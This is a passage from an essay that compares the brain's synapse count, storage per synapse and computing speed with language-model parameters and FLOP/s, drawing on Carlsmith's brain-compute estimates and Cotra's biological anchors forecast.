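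The round figure of 100 trillion synapses is vaguer. AI Impacts found textbook estimates of 60 trillion and 240 trillion for the cortex, and suspects that people who quote 100 trillion for the whole brain are assuming that nearly all synapses are in the neocortex.

Some of the highest figures rest on mistakes. An article by the neurologist David Drachman, quoted in BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, gives the neocortex 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or 140 trillion synapses. Wikipedia at one time multiplied the neocortical figure of 7,000 by all 100 billion neurons in the brain and got 700 trillion, and *Moore's Law, but on Spice* did the same. Another published estimate, 360 trillion for the cortex, assumes 29,800 synapses per neuron, but according to BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cortex*, that number does not appear in the source cited for it.

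Multiplying 7,000 by every neuron goes wrong because of the cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. It contains about 70 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, but nearly all of them are granule cells, which receive only about five synapses each. Its Purkinje cells can receive 200,000 each, but there are only about 15 million of them. Together that makes

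70 billion × 5 + 15 million × 200,000 ≈ 3.4 trillion,

or about 2 per cent of the neocortex's total. Including the cerebellum multiplies the number of neurons by five and hardly changes the number of synapses.

AI Impacts guesses that the whole brain has 180 to 320 trillion synapses. It had no good counts from outside the cortex, so it scaled up the neocortex count using the neocortex's share of the brain's volume (about 80 per cent) and energy use (44 per cent). The upper end looks too high, because if the cerebellum adds only a few trillion, the remaining regions, roughly a tenth of the brain's volume, would have to hold more synapses than the entire neocortex.

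### Complete maps of a cubic millimetre

Two teams have recently mapped nearly every synapse in a piece of cortex about the size of a grain of coarse sand. Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (2024), in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, used tissue that surgeons had removed from the temporal lobe of a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy to reach the diseased area beneath. The team cut the tissue into 5,019 sections, each about 34 millionths of a millimetre thick, photographed them and trained software to trace the cells and find the synapses.

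The software detected about 150 million synapses in 1.05 cubic millimetres. People checked a selection of nerve fibres and found that the software had missed 11 per cent of the excitatory synapses, which make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and 35 per cent of the inhibitory ones, which make it less likely. About 3 per cent of its detections were false. The team's corrected total was 153 million.

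Estimates of the whole brain's synapse count based on this fragment depend on the scaling method. Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped* describes the fragment as a millionth of a brain, which would give 150 trillion synapses, but that treats the whole brain as if it were cortex. Human cortex has roughly 500 cubic centimetres of grey matter, so scaling by volume gives only about 70 trillion. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* reports about 16,000 neurons in the fragment, or 9,400 synapses for each. Multiplying that by Drachman's 20 billion neurons gives about 190 trillion. The volume and neuron estimates differ so much because the fragment has fewer than half as many neurons per cubic millimetre as Drachman's figure implies for the average cortex. A sample from one patient's temporal lobe is not enough to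 determine which estimate is closer.

The MICrONS Consortium (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, mapped a similar volume of mouse cortex. The team cut nearly 28,000 sections in 12 days and imaged them with five electron microscopes over about six months. The project's website, MICrONS Explorer, reports 523 million synapses in about one cubic millimetre, more than three times the density of the human fragment. *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* gives a higher round figure for mouse cortex, about a billion per cubic millimetre. Applying these mouse densities to the human cortex would give 250 to 500 trillion synapses.

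150 trillion synapses is still a reasonable central estimate for the human neocortex, though the true number could be half or twice that. A total of 1,000 trillion would be surprising.

### How many bits a synapse can hold

A synapse with two distinguishable strengths can store one bit, and each doubling of the number of strengths adds another bit. That number is hard to measure, but Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, found a natural experiment that helps. Sometimes a single axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses have received the same spikes and belong to the same receiving cell, so their strengths should match if experience sets strength precisely.

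The team examined a tiny block of an adult rat's hippocampus, a region important for forming new memories. Many synapses there sit on spines, small bulbs that stick out from the dendrite. The team found ten matched pairs among the block's 287 complete spines, and seven more in tissue from two other rats. The spine heads in a pair had almost the same volume, typically varying by 8.3 per cent around their average. Spines that shared only an axon or only a dendrite were no more alike than spines picked at random.

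The calculation from there is short:

1. The largest spine head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest.
2. With a variation of 8.3 per cent, an ideal observer can tell two sizes apart 69 per cent of the time if one is about 17 per cent larger than the other.
3. The number of such steps between smallest and largest is log 60 ÷ log 1.17 ≈ 26.
4. Twenty-six sizes correspond to log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits.

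Bartol and colleagues measured spine size and used it as a proxy for strength. They had good reason to, since larger spines also have larger contact areas and more chemical messengers ready for release, and earlier studies had linked size to signal strength. But if two spines of the same size can differ in strength, size alone may give the wrong number of levels. The 69 per cent threshold is also a convention, and at 76 per cent the same data give 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

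Unlike a computer, which reads a parameter exactly every time, the brain cannot read those 4.7 bits from one spike, because a spike often fails to release any chemical messengers. If each spike had a 10 per cent chance of releasing them, averaging out the noise would take about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike per second. With a 50 per cent chance and 25 spikes per second, it would take about six seconds.

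Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, used the same block of rat tissue, with ten matched pairs and 288 spine heads. They sorted the spines by size and grouped the smallest with all those that differed from it by less than the spines in a typical matched pair differed from each other. They then started a new group with the next spine, and so on, which produced 24 groups. If all 24 sizes were equally common, each synapse would hold 4.59 bits. The sizes were somewhat unevenly distributed, which lowers the figure to 4.1 bits.

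This was more an improvement in method than a second piece of evidence, because the tissue and several of the researchers were the same. The older method was fragile. Adding one very large spine from another rat study to the 288 would have raised its result to 39 sizes, but would have raised the new method's result only from 24 to 25. The new figure of 24 still has a wide margin of error, plus or minus 5.4, because it depends on only ten pairs.

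The estimate depends more on the brain region than on the method of analysis. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation (Learning)* applies the newer analysis to the dentate gyrus, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus, and finds only five distinguishable synapse sizes, or about 2 bits. If two parts of the hippocampus differ that much, it is risky to assume 4.7 bits for the human neocortex.

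A synapse might also store information that its size does not reflect. Smith suggested in 2010 that one synapse may contain about 1,000 molecular switches. If each switch held an independent, lasting bit, the estimate of 4.7 bits would be about 200 times too low, but the number of switches does not show that the brain uses them this way. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* considers the possibility that the brain stores information in where synapses grow as well as in how strong they are.

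### How many bits a parameter can hold

Researchers can measure storage in a language model more directly, because they can choose what it learns. They train it on random facts, because a model can work out many real facts from others but can only get a random one right by storing it.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, plus a place of work determined by the employer. With 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and two choices of pronoun, each person's details contain about 48 bits of information. The researchers used a program to turn these details into short English biographies, trained models of many sizes on them, and calculated from each model's accuracy how many bits it must have stored.

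The storage limit was about 2 bits per parameter for nearly every size and shape of network. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore learn the details of roughly four million people. Reaching the limit took about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and with 100 exposures the GPT-2 models stored only 1 bit per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training did not reduce storage, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less than a dense model of the same total size, although it used just 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time. This fits Bojie Li's finding that factual knowledge depends more on total than on active parameters.

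In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on random strings instead of language. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token contained 11 bits and each string 704. They measured how much a model had memorised by calculating how many fewer bits it took to write down the strings using the trained model than without it. As they added more strings, this number rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra bits of precision stored nothing.

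One experiment found 2 bits and the other 3.6, more likely because the two teams counted different things than because the wording of the biographies varied. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested biographies with fixed wording, and their ratio of 2 bits held across their datasets. In a random string every token is information, so everything the network stores about it counts. A network that learns biographies must also store how English sentences work and how to get from a name to the right fact, and Allen-Zhu and Li didn't count either as knowledge.

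Estimates of storage per parameter vary with the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for small networks that memorised random labels. Bojie Li's study of undisclosed model sizes, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter for language models.

Models trained on ordinary text probably store less, at least of rare facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, storage of the useful facts fell to a twentieth, although the model still saw each of them 100 times. Putting a label in front of the useful text, like a web address that identifies a Wikipedia page, raised storage to about half its level without the junk.

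### Comparing the two capacities

At 4.7 bits each, 150 trillion synapses hold

150 × 10¹² × 4.7 ÷ 8 ≈ 88 × 10¹² bytes, or 88 terabytes.

That is close to Moravec's 100 terabytes, because he assumed fewer synapses but more storage for each, one byte. The table lists this alongside Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

| Store | Basis | Bits per unit | Terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human neocortex | Bartol and colleagues | 4.7 | 88 |
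| Human neocortex | Samavat and colleagues, lower figure | 4.1 | 77 |
| Human neocortex | if all its synapses were like those in the rat's dentate gyrus | 2 | 38 |
| Kimi K3 | Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 0.7 |

At 4.7 bits per synapse, the neocortex has 70 to 125 times the capacity of Kimi K3. Most of that difference comes from the number of synapses, which is 54 times the number of parameters in the model.

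The comparison favors the brain, though, because the 4.7 bits are what an observer with a microscope could read from a synapse, while the 2 to 3.6 bits are what researchers retrieved from a working network. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* explains that counting the possible states of a synapse gives an upper limit, and that the amount a network of neurons can safely retrieve has to be worked out separately.

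In a language model, the closest equivalent to a synapse's 4.7 bits is the number of bits used to store each parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li got 2 bits of knowledge out of an 8-bit parameter, a quarter of what it could hold, and 0.7 out of a 4-bit one, about a sixth. If the retrievable fraction were similar in the brain, a synapse would yield around 1 bit and the neocortex would hold some 15 to 22 terabytes of retrievable information, though this is only a guess by analogy. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) proposes a framework for quantifying the information stored in the connections of a simple type of network. According to its abstract, such a framework existed for the firing of neurons but not for the connections between them.

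The brain could store much less than this, because it has to keep learning without erasing what it already knows. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* finds that in a mathematical model of on-off synapses, storage grows only with the square root of the number of synapses once that number is large. A hundred times as many synapses would then store only ten times as much. Matched pairs may also waste some capacity, since two synapses that always end up with the same strength store the same information twice.

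### What people actually remember

A person may use very little of their brain's storage capacity. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated the content of human memory from behaviour rather than from synapses. He used experiments in which people read text or looked at pictures and later took memory tests, and from the results he estimated how fast they stored lasting information and how fast they lost it. They stored around 2 bits per second, which adds up to about 3 billion bits over the waking hours of a 70-year life. After allowing for forgetting, Landauer estimated the total at roughly a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

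Later work suggests that Landauer's tests missed some of what people remember. In 2008 the psychologist Timothy Brady and colleagues showed volunteers 2,500 pictures of objects for three seconds each. The volunteers could usually pick out the object they had seen even when the alternative was the same object in a different state, such as a cabinet with its door open instead of closed. A memory test can detect only the details it covers, so an estimate like Landauer's is closer to a minimum.

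A more serious objection is that such tests leave out skills. Someone who learns to ride a bicycle or to recognise a friend's walk has stored something that a quiz about pictures doesn't measure. The tests also don't measure the visual system and the knowledge of language that let a person reduce a scene or a sentence to a few memorable bits, which also take up synapses.

Still, Landauer's estimate of a billion bits is about 1/700,000 of the capacity that 4.7 bits per synapse implies, so it would have to be far too low for memory to be nearly full. Even Steven Byrnes's ceiling of 100 billion bits is only 1/7,000 of that capacity. In 2019 Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated that an adult's knowledge of English, mostly the meanings of words, takes only about 1.5 megabytes. Landauer speculated that the surplus capacity is useful, and that people recall facts so flexibly because they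 have far more hardware than the facts require.

Kimi K3 can hold up to 5.6 trillion bits at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate, 5,600 times what Landauer thought a person remembers. That ratio falls between Geoffrey Hinton's two guesses about how much more GPT-4 knew than a person, although a model may know less than it can hold.

### How far one synapse equals one parameter

One parameter per synapse is a fairly good rule for comparing capacity, although people adopted it without measuring anything. If a synapse stores 4.7 bits, it is equivalent to between 1.3 and 2.4 parameters. If the brain can retrieve only about 1 bit from each synapse, the equivalent is between 0.2 and 0.6 parameters. The growth trend from GPT-3 to Kimi K3 reaches 125 trillion parameters in late 2034, and using any of these ratios instead of one to one only shifts the date when models match the brain's synaptic capacity to between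 2031 and 2036.

Treating one parameter as equivalent to one synapse is a very poor guide to how much information each stores. With 150 trillion synapses and a billion remembered bits, the brain has 150,000 synapses for every bit, while a language model can store 2 bits in one parameter. One parameter can therefore store as much as 300,000 synapses, or 3,000 if Byrnes's ceiling is closer to the truth.

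A forecaster who used estimates of stored content instead of synapse counts would get a date that has already passed. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, could store three times Landauer's billion bits in 2019, and GPT-3 could store more than three times Byrnes's ceiling a year later. Neither model could do most of what an educated adult can do.

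## Calculations of how much computing the brain does

Synapses and parameters do work as well as storing information, and a count of them ignores how often each one acts. Several forecasters have therefore compared operations per second instead. The number of connections still enters the calculation:

model's FLOP/s = active parameters × tokens per second × 2

brain's FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

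The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition. A spike either happens or doesn't, so there is nothing to multiply, and one addition may be enough.

Forecasters also had practical reasons for the change. Chip makers rate their products in FLOP/s, so it is easy to work out when a computer of a given speed will be affordable. A network that needs more arithmetic to run also needs more to train. This link to training mattered most to Open Philanthropy, where Ajeya Cotra used Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing in her forecasting model.

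### From spikes to FLOP/s

For his 2020 study, Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. He wanted a number of FLOP/s that would be enough to do everything the brain can do, given the right software. The smallest sufficient number could be much lower. He gave most weight to an estimate based on the brain's mechanisms:

1. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. Each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second in total.
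3. Modelling the effect of one spike takes 1 to 100 FLOP, so the whole brain needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The firing rate in step 2 is based mainly on the brain's energy supply, because spikes use a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes per second. Assumptions that understated the energy used per spike raised the figure to only 0.94. Recordings from living brains often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

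This step explains most of the disagreement between Kurzweil and Moravec. If Kurzweil had assumed one calculation per second at each connection instead of 200, his method would have given 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec's figure.

In step 3, one FLOP is enough if a spike only adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The effect actually builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and one published estimate for computing this is 40 FLOP. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 covers this and allows for other complications.

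A model of the brain must also calculate when each neuron fires. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but the model may have to update each neuron hundreds or thousands of times per second, so the cost is similar. It depends on how detailed the model is:

| Model of a neuron | Updates per second | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit, as in artificial networks | 100 | 100 | 10¹³ |
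| Izhikevich's model, which reproduces many known firing patterns | 1,000 | about 10,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane | 10,000 | about 1 million | 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith thought the Hodgkin-Huxley model was more detailed than necessary, and had the impression that many computational neuroscientists would agree.

He allowed up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, one of the largest uncertainties in the calculation. He judged that other kinds of signalling added little. For example, many chemical messengers that diffuse through the tissue act slowly and on whole groups of cells, and a neuron may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of them.

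The range could still be too low, because it includes no computation for synapses between spikes. If a program had to update every synapse each millisecond, it would need 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update.

The estimate could also be far too high, because counting a machine's parts can greatly overstate how much computing it does. Nvidia's V100 chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and get 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 200,000 times its actual speed of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

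### Functions, energy and communication

Carlsmith's other three methods avoid some of these assumptions but introduce their own.

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | synapses, spikes and neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functions | Moravec's retina calculation | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functions | networks that imitate cells in the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functions | image classifiers and the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
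| Energy limit | the minimum cost of erasing a bit | at most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | comparison with a V100 chip | 10¹⁴ or less |
| Communication | comparison with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, and scales the machine's computing up to the whole brain. For the visual cortex, Carlsmith used an image classifier that needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the roughly ten pictures per second that people can recognise. He then guessed what share of the visual cortex does the same job, and how much larger a classifier would have to be to see as well as a person. In his middle case the share is 1 per cent and the classifier must be 100 times larger, which gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. This is at best a weak check, because he admitted that part of his highest adjustment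 came "out of thin air".

The two retina estimates are so far apart because they measure different things. Moravec's figure is for finding edges and movement, and comes to 1,000 calculations per second for each nerve fibre. The newer networks predict when the cells will fire, and need 10 million to 100 million FLOP/s per cell. One of them uses 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict how 2,500 cells respond to an image of 50 by 50 pixels. The image classifier can sort ten much larger pictures per second into 1,000 categories with half as much computing. Imitating nerve cells can evidently take far more computing than doing a comparable job some other way.

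The energy limit comes from Landauer's principle, a result in physics. Erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

Ordinary computer arithmetic erases at least one bit per FLOP. The brain might compute while erasing fewer, so this is not a strict limit on the FLOP/s needed to match it. But the brain seems to use far more energy than the physical minimum. A typical spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Paul Christiano, who advised on the study, was confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP, its chemical fuel, to do the work of one FLOP. That would lower the limit to about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

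The communication method starts from how fast information moves around the brain. Christiano roughly estimated 10¹¹ bytes per second over short distances and 10⁹ over long ones. A V100 chip moves at least ten times as much over each. If the brain has the same ratio of computing to communication as the V100, it does no more than the chip's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That assumption is doubtful, though, because storing one byte for every synapse would take thousands of V100s.

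AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* measures communication with a benchmark that times how fast a computer can follow links through a large random network. It estimates that the brain is one to thirty times as fast on this measure as Sequoia, the supercomputer on which IBM ran its 2012 simulation. Top supercomputers perform 500 to 600 FLOP for every link they follow, and applying that ratio to the brain gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Because AI Impacts counted each spike arriving at a synapse as one link, this result is another version of the mechanistic estimate, with 500 to 600 FLOP per spike instead of 1 to 100.

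Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at less than 10 per cent. He called the evidence far from settled, and warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low figures.

When Carlsmith published his main range in 2020, existing computers already covered it. A V100 chip, which cost about $10,000, was faster than the lower end, and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, was faster than the upper end. Carlsmith did not expect this speed alone to make human-level AI possible, because the software was still missing.

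### A deep network for one neuron

The strongest evidence for a much higher estimate comes from an experiment in which Beniaguev, Segev and London trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a single pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex. They reported it in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), and the journal *Neuron* published the final version in 2021.

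The researchers sent random patterns of spikes to the model cell's synapses and recorded the cell's voltage and the spikes it produced. They trained networks to predict both, millisecond by millisecond, from the incoming spikes alone. Accurate prediction required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each, which accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in the cell's voltage.

They then removed the effect of NMDA receptors from the model cell. These receptors respond to the voltage around them as well as to the chemical messenger, and their effect lasts comparatively long, so the effect of one input depends on which others have just arrived nearby. Without them, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Most of the difficulty therefore came from the NMDA receptors, and the rest of the cell's biology was fairly easy to imitate.

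Carlsmith calculated what the larger network costs to run. The cell has 1,278 inputs, and each channel takes in 35 time steps:

- First layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million multiplications per millisecond
- Other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million

Counting additions, the total for one neuron is nearly 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. A brain of 100 billion such neurons would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times Carlsmith's central figure.

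The calculation also changes the ratio of parameters to synapses. A network of this type uses each weight once per time step, so it must have about 9 million weights, or 7,000 for each of the cell's synapses. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* put the network's total at only hundreds of thousands of weights.

It is unclear whether thinking needs all this detail. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, estimates that one neuron is as complex as 600 to 900 simple artificial units, but leaves open for future work how much of that complexity the brain uses. There are several reasons to doubt that the brain uses all of it.

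The network had to predict individual spikes to the millisecond, but the brain may not depend on such precision. Carlsmith guesses that in many parts of the brain only the rate of firing matters. The inputs were also random, unlike those a cell receives in a working brain, and the network was imitating another model whose accuracy is uncertain. Beniaguev and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller network might do just as well.

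Older studies reproduced the behaviour of simulated pyramidal cells fairly well with much smaller networks. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues explained 94 per cent of the variation in one such cell's responses with a two-layer network, and 82 per cent with a single layer. They used a different test, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with those for the seven-layer network.

A system can also be hard to predict without being able to do anything useful. For example, forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but nobody can use a hurricane in place of one. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested a good test for neurons, which is to try to teach a living one a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it, but if one did, that would be strong evidence for the higher estimates.

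Landauer's principle gives another reason for doubt. Ordinary arithmetic with 8-bit numbers erases at least 8 bits per operation, so a 20-watt computer at body temperature could do at most 9 × 10²⁰ operations per second, less than half of what 100 billion copies of the network need. The brain therefore cannot be doing all that arithmetic in the ordinary way, though it could get the same result through a physical process that uses less energy.

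### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have mostly kept Carlsmith's figure or raised it by a factor of ten or more. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, gives the range in the literature as 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and says there is no canonical answer. It is less reliable on memory, because it says a synapse has 4.7 distinguishable states when the measurement it cites found 4.7 bits, or about 26 states.

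*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that the hardest tasks need about as much computing as a human brain. It raises Carlsmith's figure to about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. The increase makes sense as an allowance for AI systems that use computing less efficiently than the brain, but it is not new evidence about the brain. The model allows for an error of a factor of 100 in either direction.

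*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives the highest of these estimates, 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. It multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP each and by a maximum firing rate of 1,000 to 2,000 times per second. No brain could sustain that firing rate, because it would need thousands of times the energy available for spikes. At one spike per second per neuron, the same calculation gives roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, well inside Carlsmith's range.

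*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews efforts to copy brains in software, which is a stricter goal than matching what brains can do. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unresolved which biological details such a copy needs. The level of detail greatly affects the computing required, with 2008 estimates cited by Carlsmith ranging from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for a model of single molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues also report that memory and the speed of the connections between chips have replaced processing speed as the main hardware obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain.

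### Kimi K3 at 50 tokens per second

Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters. If it writes 50 tokens per second, it runs at

104 × 10⁹ × 2 × 50 ≈ 10¹³ FLOP/s.

This estimate leaves out the computing needed to relate each token to the earlier text, which grows with the length of the text. The estimate is at the bottom of Carlsmith's range and 1 per cent of his central figure. Kimi K3's total parameter count is about 3 per cent of 100 trillion, and its active parameter count is 0.1 per cent.

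The model compares better with the brain on operations per second than on active parameters because it uses each active parameter so often. At 50 tokens per second, each active parameter accounts for 100 FLOP/s. By Carlsmith's figures, a synapse accounts for 0.1 to 100 FLOP/s, so one active parameter does as much arithmetic as 1 to 1,000 synapses.

The example shows that 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough for some difficult intellectual work, such as answering graduate-level science questions better than specialists do. No system could show this when Carlsmith wrote his report. Kimi K3 sees poorly and has no body to control, so the example does not show that 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough for everything a brain does.

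Speed in FLOP/s also does not measure how able a model is. If Moonshot AI ran Kimi K3 on faster chips at 500 tokens per second, the model would reach 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and give the same answers sooner. Running the model also requires enough memory to hold its parameters. An RTX 5090 is ten times as fast as the example needs, but its memory could hold only about 1 per cent of Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter.

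Comparing the computing used for a whole task avoids the problem of speed. Kimi K3 took about two hours to do the astrophysics project that Moonshot AI thought would take a researcher one to two weeks. The model would have used about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP if it wrote continuously at 50 tokens per second, or about 2 × 10¹⁸ if it also read 10 million tokens of papers and program output. A researcher's brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would do 1.4 to 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 40 to 80 working hours, roughly a hundred times the larger figure for the model. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the brain would use about as much as the model. The number of tokens is a guess, but the estimate for the brain is much more uncertain.

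### Which units to compare

The right unit depends on whether the question is about storing information, running a model or training it.

| Purpose | Brain | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | synapses × bits per synapse | total parameters × bits per parameter |
| Running | synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike | active parameters × tokens per second × 2 |
| Training | FLOP/s × seconds of learning | active parameters × training tokens × 6 |

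Comparing synapses with total parameters is reasonable for storage capacity, and one parameter per synapse is probably right to within a factor of about five.

FLOP/s is the better unit for comparing a running model with the brain, because it includes how often each connection is used. But the brain's FLOP/s is uncertain by a factor of 10,000, so a forecaster who uses it should give a range of dates. If the computing that $1,000 buys doubles every 16 months, as it did between Moravec's estimate and 2025, it takes almost 18 years to rise from the bottom of Carlsmith's range to the top.

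The computing needed for training depends on how much a system learns from, as well as on its parameters or FLOP/s, so the natural comparison is between the total operations in a training run and those in a brain while it learns. A brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does about 6 × 10²³ FLOP over 20 years. Kimi K2's training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much. Across the rest of Carlsmith's range for the brain's FLOP/s, Kimi K2's training took between a twentieth of the brain's total and 500 times as much.

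This is the least secure of the three comparisons, even if Carlsmith's central figure is right. Training starts from random parameters, whereas a child is born with a brain that evolution has already shaped. A forecaster therefore has to decide how much of evolution to count as training, which can't be determined by any measurement of an adult brain.

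## The biological anchors model of 2020 and what it forecast

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used six estimates of the computation needed to train transformative AI, because nobody knows how much of evolution to count as training for the human brain. The lowest counts only what a brain computes while a person grows up, and the highest counts what every animal brain has computed since neurons first evolved. She called the estimates "biological anchors", gave each a probability, and worked out when someone could afford training runs of those sizes.

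Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, which she pictured as raising economic growth from about 3 per cent a year to about 30. She considered only one route to it, training a single very large model.

### The steps of the model

The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the training compute that a transformative model would need with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Reduce that figure each year to allow for algorithmic progress.
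3. Multiply the FLOP that a dollar will buy by the most that anyone would spend on one training run.
4. For each year, work out the probability that the compute needed is no more than the compute someone could afford.

The first step contains most of the biology and most of the uncertainty. The lifetime and evolution anchors give training compute directly. The genome anchor and the three neural network anchors first estimate how much compute the model needs to run, then how much training data it needs.

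### A lifetime and all of evolution

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra assumed that an intelligent person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to get from birth to their most productive age. With Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, that gives

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

This was only ten times the training compute of AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 system for playing the video game StarCraft. That much compute would have cost $10 million at Cotra's rather optimistic 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

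She thought 10²⁴ was far too low and raised it a thousandfold, admitting that the size of the increase was somewhat arbitrary. Her main reason was that AI systems need much more experience than people do. GPT-3 had trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar had played StarCraft for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies also start with help from evolution, such as a readiness to recognise faces. Finally, Paul Christiano had found that human technologies typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts.

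The result, 10²⁷ FLOP, still seemed low to Cotra. She argued that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have already trained a transformative model, or at least one with a huge economic effect. She therefore ruled out everything below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and assigned less probability to values up to 10²⁷. This raised the median for the lifetime anchor to 10²⁸ FLOP.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, objected that she had applied this kind of evidence in only one direction. He argued that deep learning was doing worse than one would expect if transformative AI were one order of magnitude away, but much better than if it were fifteen away. The objection is fair, and correcting for it would have made her forecast earlier.

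The evolution anchor rests on much rougher figures. Cotra took about 10¹⁶ seconds for the time since the first neurons. She assumed that a typical ancestor had a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, which performs about 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

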